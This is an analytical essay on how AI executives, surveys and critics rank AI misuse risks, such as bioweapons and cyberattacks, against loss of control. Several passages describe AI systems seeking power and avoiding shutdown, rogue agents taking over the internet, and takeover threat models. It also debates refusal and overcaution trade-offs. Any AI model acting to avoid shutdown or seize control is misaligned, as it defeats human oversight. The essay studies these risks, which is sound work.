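By the summer of 2026, Amodei was again ranking the dangers mainly by when he expected them to arrive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he wrote that serious cyber risks had already arrived, biological risks "may soon follow", and serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. Until then he had mostly asked for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests. He now wanted compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models.

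In September he went further and called for AI development to slow down. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Six months was his earliest estimate, but in 2023 he had placed such dangers beyond the next two to three years. The break-ins by AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed over the summer probably explain much of the change.

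Amodei still warns about bioweapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that later that month he told the council that AI was the top issue in global security and proposed a ban on AI bioweapons. Kennedy notes that he repeated the bioweapons warning in November. He once expected the dangers to arrive over many years, but they now all seem close to him, so timing no longer helps much in ranking them.

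### Who would want to start an epidemic?

Amodei's fear of biological attacks with AI rests on the claim that people able to kill on a large scale rarely want to. Today, someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner may want to release one but lacks the skill and discipline. If AI can coach the loner through the work, someone with the motive will also have the ability.

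Unlike Amodei, Righetti calculates the risk by assuming that people who gain the ability to cause harm through AI are less likely to try than trained biologists are. On that assumption, the risk grows more slowly than the number of people able to cause harm. If Amodei is right, it should grow faster than that number.

Past attacks are little help in deciding between them. Amodei's own examples are mostly skilled people: the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs by post for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. These cases show that experts sometimes commit murder, but not how many unskilled people would have tried something similar if they had been able to.

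Amodei raises an objection to his own argument that he thinks others neglect, which is that violent people may not be drawn to biology. A disease could infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and takes months of patient work even with help. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years, and he notes that committed terrorists have shown patience. His argument therefore requires only that a very small share of people try, though nobody knows how small that share is.

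### Testing the 2023 forecast

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years they would fill in all the remaining steps, unless developers put guardrails in place. That could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large attack. The period he named ran from July 2025 to July 2026 and is now over.

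News reports tended to omit that the forecast was about what models could do without guardrails, which made it sound bolder than it was. He also spoke of a substantial risk, not a certainty, so a single outcome can't refute the forecast. One can still ask whether things went the way he expected.

He was most accurate about the models' knowledge. Before the two years were up, models were outscoring expert virologists on practical laboratory questions. People who expected chatbots to offer nothing beyond what a search engine provides were less accurate. But chatbots gave some wrong advice in the Active Site trial, which shows that even the strong models of 2025 had gaps in their knowledge.

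The same trial is the best evidence on whether many more people could do the work. It took place at the start of Amodei's period and nearly met his condition, because the chatbots ran without their biology filters. The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain, but if AI had already filled in all the missing pieces, far more than 5% of the chatbot group should have finished.

No trial of that size exists for the end of the period. Amodei's statements suggest that the change had not fully arrived. In January 2026 he wrote that models were "likely now approaching" the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. In June, a month before the three years were up, he still described biological risks as something that might follow soon. In September an AI safety expert warned that biology might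 yet have its "'Mythos' moment", according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). Mythos was the model that had shown how dangerous AI could be in cybersecurity.

Amodei also wrote in January that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This is close to the gain from Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial of written work. If the figure comes from that trial, it describes an improvement in plans, which are still far from a finished weapon.

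Nobody is known to have carried out a large biological attack with AI's help. Common Dreams noted that Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist with harmful aims, even in the five worrying cases from its own records. This is weak evidence about the forecast, because the leading developers did add guardrails and such attacks would be rare anyway. Open-weight models are a partial exception to the guardrails. If open-weight models were less than a year behind the best models, anyone could have had an unprotected model by mid-2026 that was about as good as the best of mid-2025. But the mid-2025 models are roughly the ones that made no clear difference to beginners in the laboratory.

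Judging Amodei's claims more exactly would require a measurement from 2023, but Anthropic described its study of that year only broadly. More generally, experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) concluded that gaps in testing and data make it hard to set credible baselines or track changes over time. On the available evidence, Amodei was right about the direction of change and roughly right about the models' knowledge, but probably too early about how many people could turn that knowledge into a weapon.

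### Hassabis and Altman

Hassabis has mostly described misuse and loss of control together. In June 2025 he told CNN that he worried less about jobs than about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands and a lack of guardrails on increasingly autonomous systems. A year later he signed a joint letter with Altman and Amodei calling for laws to stop people using AI to make biological weapons. Semafor quotes their warning that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions. The letter shows what its signatories could all agree on, which may not be what any one of them fears most.

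Altman's statements show how much the ranking depends on the wording of the question. In a blog post in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he said he worried most about misuse, in which a hostile actor gets superintelligence before others can defend themselves and uses it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or rob the financial system. He was less concerned about loss of control, though he considered it very grave.

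This apparent reversal may reflect different criteria. In 2015 he ranked threats by whether they could end humanity, and in 2025 by how much they worried him, which also depends on how likely and how near they seem. OpenAI has since moved closer to Amodei's position on pace. According to Ma, it backed Anthropic's call in September 2026 to slow the development of frontier models.

All three executives gain or lose money depending on how the public and governments see these risks. A warning that a product could help kill millions also advertises its abilities. Fear of misuse can help companies that sell closed models compete with rivals that give their weights away, and rich companies can more easily afford compulsory testing. Amodei has called for an end to sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Kennedy observes that investors bought Anthropic's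 shares in November 2026 despite Amodei's dire predictions, though the company had yet to make a net profit.

But playing the risks down can also be very profitable. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls this "the trap": AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes it very hard for anyone to restrain it. Some of what he says also goes against his company's commercial interests. He names AI developers as a danger in themselves, and he reports that Anthropic's biology filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models. This makes the warnings harder to dismiss as marketing, though the forecasts could be sincere and still be wrong.

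### What AI leaders tell journalists in private

In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that its journalists had privately asked almost every AI leader they spoke to which AI risk worried them most. Almost all of them named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop.

The Axios report is some evidence that the leaders mean what they say in public about biology. If they thought the danger was invented, at least a few would probably have said so or named something else. But Axios doesn't name the leaders, quote their answers, or say when it asked them or how many people "almost all" refers to. Chief executives also know that what they tell a reporter off the record may end up in an article, so they may not have been fully candid.

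The question also doesn't separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be. Axios itself calls the pathogen scenario plausible but not likely. Someone who finds loss of control almost as frightening as the pathogen scenario would give the same one-word answer as someone who finds it absurd. The leaders' agreement is also weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be, because they read the same test results and talk to one another, and five of them had signed the letter on bioweapons the month before.

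A pathogen may also be the most comfortable answer for a company to give. The attacker would be an outsider, and the remedy includes filters that several developers already have. Naming loss of control would mean saying that the company's own product might be the danger, and naming a seizure of power would cast suspicion on its leaders or their government customers. Amodei named both dangers in his January essay and ranked a seizure of power above a pathogen. If he was among those Axios asked, he gave either an unusual answer or a simpler one than he had published.

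### Damage that can't be undone

Amodei's ranking makes more sense if permanence matters as much as the number of deaths. An epidemic could kill millions, but it would end, and the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone and no longer needed human soldiers or police might never fall. He describes some uses of AI as an attempt to "permanently steal" people's freedom. He also fears that whoever leads in AI could use it to build better AI and never be caught up with.

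By the same reasoning, Hinton's main fear ranks above nearly everything else, because nobody recovers from extinction. This also explains why Amodei discusses mirror life, a much more speculative danger. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like left and right gloves. Scientists might one day build bacteria with the opposite handedness, which the enzymes of existing organisms might be unable to break down. In the worst case, these bacteria could spread without limit and destroy all other life. A group of scientists estimated in 2024 that making them might be possible in one to a few decades, and Amodei worries that very powerful AI could shorten that time. Such misuse would be as irreversible as any AI takeover, but it would require AI far more capable than the models available when he wrote.

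### Would a well-aligned model make misuse easier?

How misuse compares with loss of control also depends on what "well aligned" means. If it means that a model does what its user wants, then solving alignment could make misuse worse, because the model would also become more reliable for terrorists. Amodei begins his chapter on destruction by assuming that developers have solved the problem of control. The geniuses in his imagined AI country then follow instructions like mercenaries, and anyone can hire them, including a terrorist.

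To prevent misuse, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a few kinds of request no matter who makes them, such as help with biological weapons, and runs a separate filter in case someone gets around the training. These safeguards can stop customers from misusing Claude, but they offer little protection from the governments and companies Amodei worries about most, since those may run the safeguards themselves.

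Hinton wants a different kind of alignment, in which future AI systems care about people as a mother cares for her baby. Today's systems, he says, mainly care about achieving whatever goal someone gives them. He thinks a mother-like AI would not want to rewrite the part of itself that cares about people. Such a system should refuse to hurt people even if its owner ordered it to, so it would protect against both misuse and takeover. He also wants research on ensuring that the most powerful AI can control malevolent systems built by bad actors, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

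An AI able to overrule a bad owner could also overrule a good one. If a mistake in training made it care about slightly the wrong thing, its developers might not be able to correct it. An obedient system is easier to correct but also easier to misuse. Hinton's proposal therefore depends on getting the AI's values right before it becomes too powerful to change, and he told Kennedy that the world isn't putting nearly enough effort into working out how. He accepts that people would no longer be in charge and thinks the heads of technology companies will resist the idea for that reason.

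## What surveys and interviews show about the wider field

Several teams have asked AI researchers what worries them about AI. When researchers have to name a single worry, more of them name misuse than human extinction. Estimates of the share who worry about misuse at all range from about a tenth in one survey to more than four-fifths in another, largely because the surveys asked different things.

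### One worry each

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had doctorates.

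Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by "misuse" at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk, the danger that AI causes extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe, came to 3.4%.

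O'Donovan and colleagues use "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, which may be merely careless, and "malicious use" for deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public. Some answers are hard to sort this way. The team's example of misuse is an answer calling AI a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, found that many answers left it unclear who would do the harm or whether they would mean it, and writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific use. The AI leaders who told Axios that they feared a killer pathogen were much more specific.

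The share who most feared deliberate misuse could be well above 10.6%, because some of the answers about misinformation, manipulation and fraud also described people causing harm on purpose. If every answer in those three categories and the "misuse" category did, and none was counted twice, the total would be about 32%. The 3.4% for existential risk is also a narrow count, since another 4.0% named alignment and control. But even if everyone in both groups was thinking of AI escaping human control, they would make up at most 7.4%, which is still less than the 10.6% for misuse.

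O'Donovan and colleagues think the results suggest that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie in how people use it. But the question allowed only one answer, so the results don't show that respondents dismissed the risks they left out. Someone who wrote "criminals" may have been almost as worried about extinction.

### Worries on a list

Respondents to the same survey also chose possible harms from a list, picking as many as they liked. They most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Yet in their own words, only 0.9% had mentioned fraud and 1.2% security. Researchers seem to recognise cybercrime as a danger when they see it on a list, but few mention it unprompted.

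Members of the British public had chosen the same top three in a 2023 government survey. Researchers may know much more about how AI works, but this similarity suggests that they get much of their general sense of its harms from the same news as everyone else.

Surveys produce the highest figures when people rate each danger separately. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest wave, from 2024, and summarizes their views on advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 wave asked 2,778 respondents how much concern each of 11 bad scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, as Pillay (2024) reported in TIME.

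*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that more than half of respondents thought several scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including misinformation, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. According to DailyAI, 86% were this concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and more than 70% about the manipulation of public opinion and about the engineering of weapons. Respondents could rate all 11 scenarios as serious, so these percentages are weak evidence of which dangers they would put first.

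The AI Impacts survey is better known for its question about extinction. Half of the respondents in 2023 put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the question's framing promotes such fears. Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. The result conflicts less with UCL's 3.4% than it seems to, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen.

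### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to choose their main concerns and estimate probabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, in this case three. Between rounds, the experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to the most eminent person in the group, and reading other people's reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently. The method can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

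The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Each expert picked the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, and 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Concentration of power followed at 23.5%, then disinformation and influence at 22.1%.

Letting experts choose three worries instead of one greatly raises the share who name any given worry. If each of an expert's three choices was equally likely to be their greatest worry, about 9% would have named weapons and cyberattacks as their only answer, which is close to UCL's 10.6% for malicious use. The categories don't match exactly, because the Delphi study listed fraud and disinformation separately, so deliberate misuse as a whole probably worried its experts more than this comparison suggests.

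The experts also estimated how much harm each risk might do, but only for risks they knew well, dividing their probability among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they put the probability of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030 at 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if organisations and governments added no new measures, and at 12% with practical, cost-effective measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those measures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

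The one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years covers much more than mass death. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. Americans alone reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, so an expert who added up several years of AI-assisted crime worldwide might pass $100 billion without imagining any single disaster.

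Epidemics probably account for only a small part of the 21%. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% a year, assuming more capable AI. That comes to about 7% over five years, for an epidemic with a tenth of the deaths that the Delphi study set as its threshold. The two studies asked different experts, and Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, rather than medians. Still, the gap suggests that many of the Delphi experts had other harms in mind that the category also covered, such as financial losses or the use of autonomous weapons in war.

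The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with new measures in place. If the risks were independent, at 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, since one catastrophe would probably make others more likely. The high minimum also suggests that the experts found it hard to give very small probabilities on this scale, so their ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

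Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030. Their example of a stricter definition of catastrophe required 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion, or a war in which AI weapons killed two million people, would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not under that definition. Both sets of figures can therefore be right, though the definition may not explain the whole gap, because different people made the forecasts.

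Asking about each kind of harm separately avoids much of this confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 with separate questions on harm caused directly by AI, financial losses from cybercrime, and large economies sliding into authoritarianism. For many of the questions, forecasters considered several scenarios for how fast AI would improve. The difference between their answers for each scenario roughly shows how much risk they think faster progress would add, which a single probability can't show.

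### What researchers say in conversation

Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but let them explain their views. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and the other five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes 11 of the conversations, which were paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes.

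Gates mainly wanted to discuss two arguments for expecting AI to escape human control: that developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intend, and that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off, since both would help it succeed. The researchers were split on both arguments. In the conversations, 17 of them (about 18%) said that misuse worried them more than misaligned AI, and 11 said that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The true share more worried about misuse may be higher, because these 17 raised the comparison themselves.

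Some researchers who rejected the arguments about control expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work. Others thought that testing would catch faults before release, that nobody would give an AI such badly chosen goals, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Some pointed out that society copes even though humans are also badly aligned with one another.

Even if these reasons are right, most of them don't rule out misuse, since a well-aligned model may still obey a malicious user. Someone who trusts engineers to fix their mistakes may therefore see malicious users as the main remaining danger. Not all of the 17 need have reasoned this way, but a person can consistently worry about misuse while worrying little about loss of control.

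Five to six months later, Gates contacted the participants again. Of those who responded, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These changes came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't explain them. But the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, and Gates had no comparison group. Gates also thought that friendliness and professional status made people more open, regardless of how strong the arguments were. Since the interviews were mostly about control, they may have changed few minds about misuse.

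A year after Gates's interviews, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories, received answers from 37 and interviewed 21. The letter warned of losing control of civilisation, but most of these signatories weren't mainly worried about that. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

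Several of them described particular crimes. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand feared that criminals would use cloned voices to fake kidnappings and demand ransoms, and that someone might use AI to produce toxic agents. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about countries adapting the models for war. He had supported open-source technology all his life, but now found it "deeply uncomfortable" to consider whether models this powerful should be open. A summary in Communications of the ACM also lists the abuse of open-source models among the signatories' main concerns.

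These interviews show that people signed the letter for many reasons, so not every signature can be counted as a fear of extinction. They reveal little about how common each worry was, because the sample was small and everyone in it had already signed a warning about AI. The signatories gave much more specific answers than most people in the UCL survey. They may have thought harder about misuse, but a half-hour interview also draws out more detail than a text box.

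### Worries and recorded incidents

The risks that researchers and developers write about also give some indication of what worries them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared those risks with harm that has already happened. The data on harm came from a database of 869 incidents, drawn from news reports up to January 2025. The researchers' risks came from a repository of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The developers' risks came from model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the risks in the model cards.

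The gap between 22% and 17% may partly come from how the team sorted the entries. People had sorted the researchers' risks, but a language model, GPT-4o, sorted the incidents and the model cards. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, most of its disagreements with the human sorting involved a few categories, most often malicious use (32 cases). Rao and colleagues argue that many of these weren't errors, since a risk can belong in two categories. But if GPT-4o also applied that label to incidents more readily than people would, researchers may have overlooked malicious use less than the figures imply.

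The developers' 4% is too low for that explanation. Bias and technical failures, which developers can measure in their own models, made up about 81% of the risks in the model cards. Fraud depends on what strangers will do with a model after its release, which is much harder to foresee. For example, Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive who had not signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec he regretted that his team had released a face-recognition system in 2015 without considering that government agencies might use it to harm citizens.

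Many developers also copy their warnings. Of the 64,116 model cards that had a section on risks, about 85% contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. The 4% figure therefore shows that developers rarely warn users about misuse, though they may worry about it more often than that. That figure had quadrupled since 2022.

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents in the database, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence another 7%. Almost none involved weapons or cyberattacks, which the Delphi experts chose most often. The experts were considering how bad the harm could become, while the database counts a fake celebrity advertisement the same as an attack that kills hundreds of people. The database also depends on journalists, who are more likely to hear about a deepfake of a politician than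 a quiet computer break-in. A government that planned its defences from the database alone would spend most of its money on fraud and very little on epidemics.

### Who answered, and when

Even the largest survey covered only a small part of the field. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those emailed, and the 3,718 who named a worry are 3.7%. O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond. This could skew the results in either direction, because both worried researchers and those annoyed by the warnings have a reason to reply. The survey was also only in English, and just 8% of those who gave a country worked in China.

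People's answers also vary with how much they already know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with the subject were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Gates's follow-up is some evidence for the first explanation, since 51% reported that a single conversation had affected their beliefs. In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who thought human-level general AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

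People may also notice the dangers closest to their own work. When the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, surveyed 350 experts about AI's future, their top concerns included disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. In the Delphi study, experts rated the risks in their own fields, so the ratings for weapons and cyberattacks came from the people who know most about them. But those experts chose their fields, perhaps because they already thought the danger was serious.

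The studies were carried out at very different stages of AI's development. Gates's interviews took place before ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The Delphi experts answered at about the time Anthropic disclosed the first largely automated espionage campaign, but months before any model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. It was reasonable for a researcher in 2024 to dismiss AI-run cyberattacks, given the models available then.

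The later Delphi study gives a higher figure than the UCL survey, but this doesn't establish that worry about misuse has grown, because the two studies asked different people different questions. Most of the gap may arise because one study allowed a single choice and the other allowed three. Measuring a trend would require asking similar groups of researchers the same question about misuse year after year.

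*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. That majority may include people who fear terrorists, the AI itself or the loss of their jobs, so the result does not show how much of the desire for a slower pace comes from fear of misuse.

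## Arguments for discounting the warnings, and the replies

Researchers who discount warnings about AI misuse rarely deny that it happens. They argue that AI adds little to older dangers, that training chatbots to refuse is the wrong defence, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from more urgent problems, or that the people giving the warnings profit from them. Several of these arguments are convincing for one kind of misuse but weak for another.

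### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the most careful case that warnings neglect marginal risk. They proposed six steps for working out how much open-weight models add to the risk of a particular misuse, and tried them on sexual deepfakes. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for companies such as Meta and Hugging Face, which release or host open-weight models.

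An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case, individuals or online groups make sexual pictures of public figures or people they know. The next two steps are to describe the risks and then the defences that would exist without open models. People had long faked such pictures with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older AI methods to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media platforms could remove images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known ones.

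The fourth step is the comparison. Open image models made a clear difference because once somebody had tailored one to depict a specific person, people without any skill could use it. Developers of closed models could enforce guardrails against this, but users of open models could easily get around them. The fifth step is to consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. It was hopeless to try to stop the models from spreading, since many ran on a laptop or phone, but websites and police could still act against the tailored versions and the pictures. The last step is to state what remains uncertain, such as how much of the activity would move to encrypted channels. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk that would be hard to defend against.

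The team reached the opposite conclusion about using AI to search for software flaws. Automated tools for this had been available to attackers for years, the team knew of no evidence that criminals were succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models.

When the team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, only one covered them all. Four studies, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, lacked the comparison altogether. The biological study, for example, had found that an open language model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made the world more dangerous. Advocates of openness adopted the six steps, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the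 proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, includes them all.

Some later studies make the comparison properly. Active Site's laboratory trial had an internet-only control group, and its unfiltered chatbots were a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of the same ability. But few studies also consider defences. The trial supplied participants with materials, so it couldn't show whether a DNA company would have refused their orders, and Righetti assumed no new protections when estimating a sevenfold increase. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about safeguards, but their answers were opinions rather than measurements.

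It is less clear what to do while the evidence is missing. The low rating for software flaws rested partly on the absence of known cases, and on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic has since reported, in September 2026, that attackers used AI to find possible new flaws. That doesn't show that open models add to the risk, since Anthropic's models are closed. But open models catch up with closed ones within months, and proof that one is dangerous may come only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

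In 2024, the marginal-risk argument was a good reason to discount warnings about chatbots and biological weapons, because trials that used an internet-only group for comparison had found no significant effect. It was never a good reason to discount warnings about sexual deepfakes. The low marginal-risk rating for software flaws needs to be reassessed with current models.

### Can a model know what it is helping with?

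Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton colleagues who both worked on the framework, also argue that developers put their defences in the wrong place. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that a phishing email can be an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks an employee to click on a link. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. Developers could guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email only by making it refuse to write any emails.

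Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary biology, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering. A propagandist doesn't even need a model that is willing to lie. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much as false information to increase hesitancy about vaccines. A model could summarise the news accurately and leave the propagandist to add the misleading context. (They also count students who cheat on homework as misusing AI, but their main examples are malicious.)

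They would therefore put most defences "downstream", at the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and browser warnings can stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and suppliers can check orders for biological materials. In 2025 the two included this argument in a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades and under the control of ordinary institutions. They warn that restricting AI could backfire, because defenders would lose useful tools while determined attackers trained their own.

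Anthropic's records support much of this, since the weapons group in Yemen and the developers of surveillance software got help with tasks that looked harmless when viewed separately.

But the argument is weaker for biology than for email. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should always refuse to make. They first listed sexual deepfakes as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images, since refusing a legitimate request for one does much less damage than refusing to write emails.

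The same reasoning applies to parts of biology. Hardly anyone needs help making a virus more transmissible, so a developer can refuse everyone who asks without hindering much legitimate work. Refusals hinder more of that work as models improve and more of their ordinary advice becomes dangerous. Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biology questions on its strongest models, which is the kind of overcaution Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

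Developers can also recover some of the missing context. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, an analyst who reviews an account after hundreds of requests can judge the user's purpose much better than a model can from one request, and may match the requests to a real attack. Such review works only while the developer hosts the model, and a banned user can return under another name.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the "normal technology" view of jobs but not of misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI, so the delays that protect jobs are no defence against attacks. They also accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity for a time, leaving schools,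 hospitals and power grids at real risk.

However, they oppose giving governments broad power to decide which models companies may release. Open-weight models are only months behind, so this power would gain little time unless the government also restricted open models and access to capable closed ones. They compare this with US attempts to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. The government eventually relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

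Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They suggest AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and small businesses, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better tracking of dangerous materials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, with highly capable models remaining widely available. They therefore want many defences besides alignment, and consider resilience the most neglected.

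Resilience is hard to achieve in practice because thousands of organisations have to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little so far, and blame slow policymaking in the United States. Resilience also suits some harms better than others, since a hospital can restore its computers from backups but no one can undo the deaths from an epidemic. That makes even a few months' delay valuable, provided defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so their remaining dispute with people like Thompson is largely about how far a government should be able to force a delay.

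### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harm?

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object to the whole subject of AI catastrophe. In 2021 they co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. When the 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI training, they and their co-authors replied that AI was already causing harm, and that this harm resulted from the choices of people and companies. They named worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argue that stories about a future superintelligence shift the blame from companies to machines. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites later work by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres as one of several challenges to the motives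 and scientific standing of claims about human-level AI.

Critics have made similar complaints after each wave of warnings. An AlgoSoc opinion piece (2023) described the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, as looking more and more like "safety washing". At NeurIPS in December 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a talk called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" According to Landymore, an audience member objected that researchers already knew about the immediate problems she had raised, such as chatbot addiction. She replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

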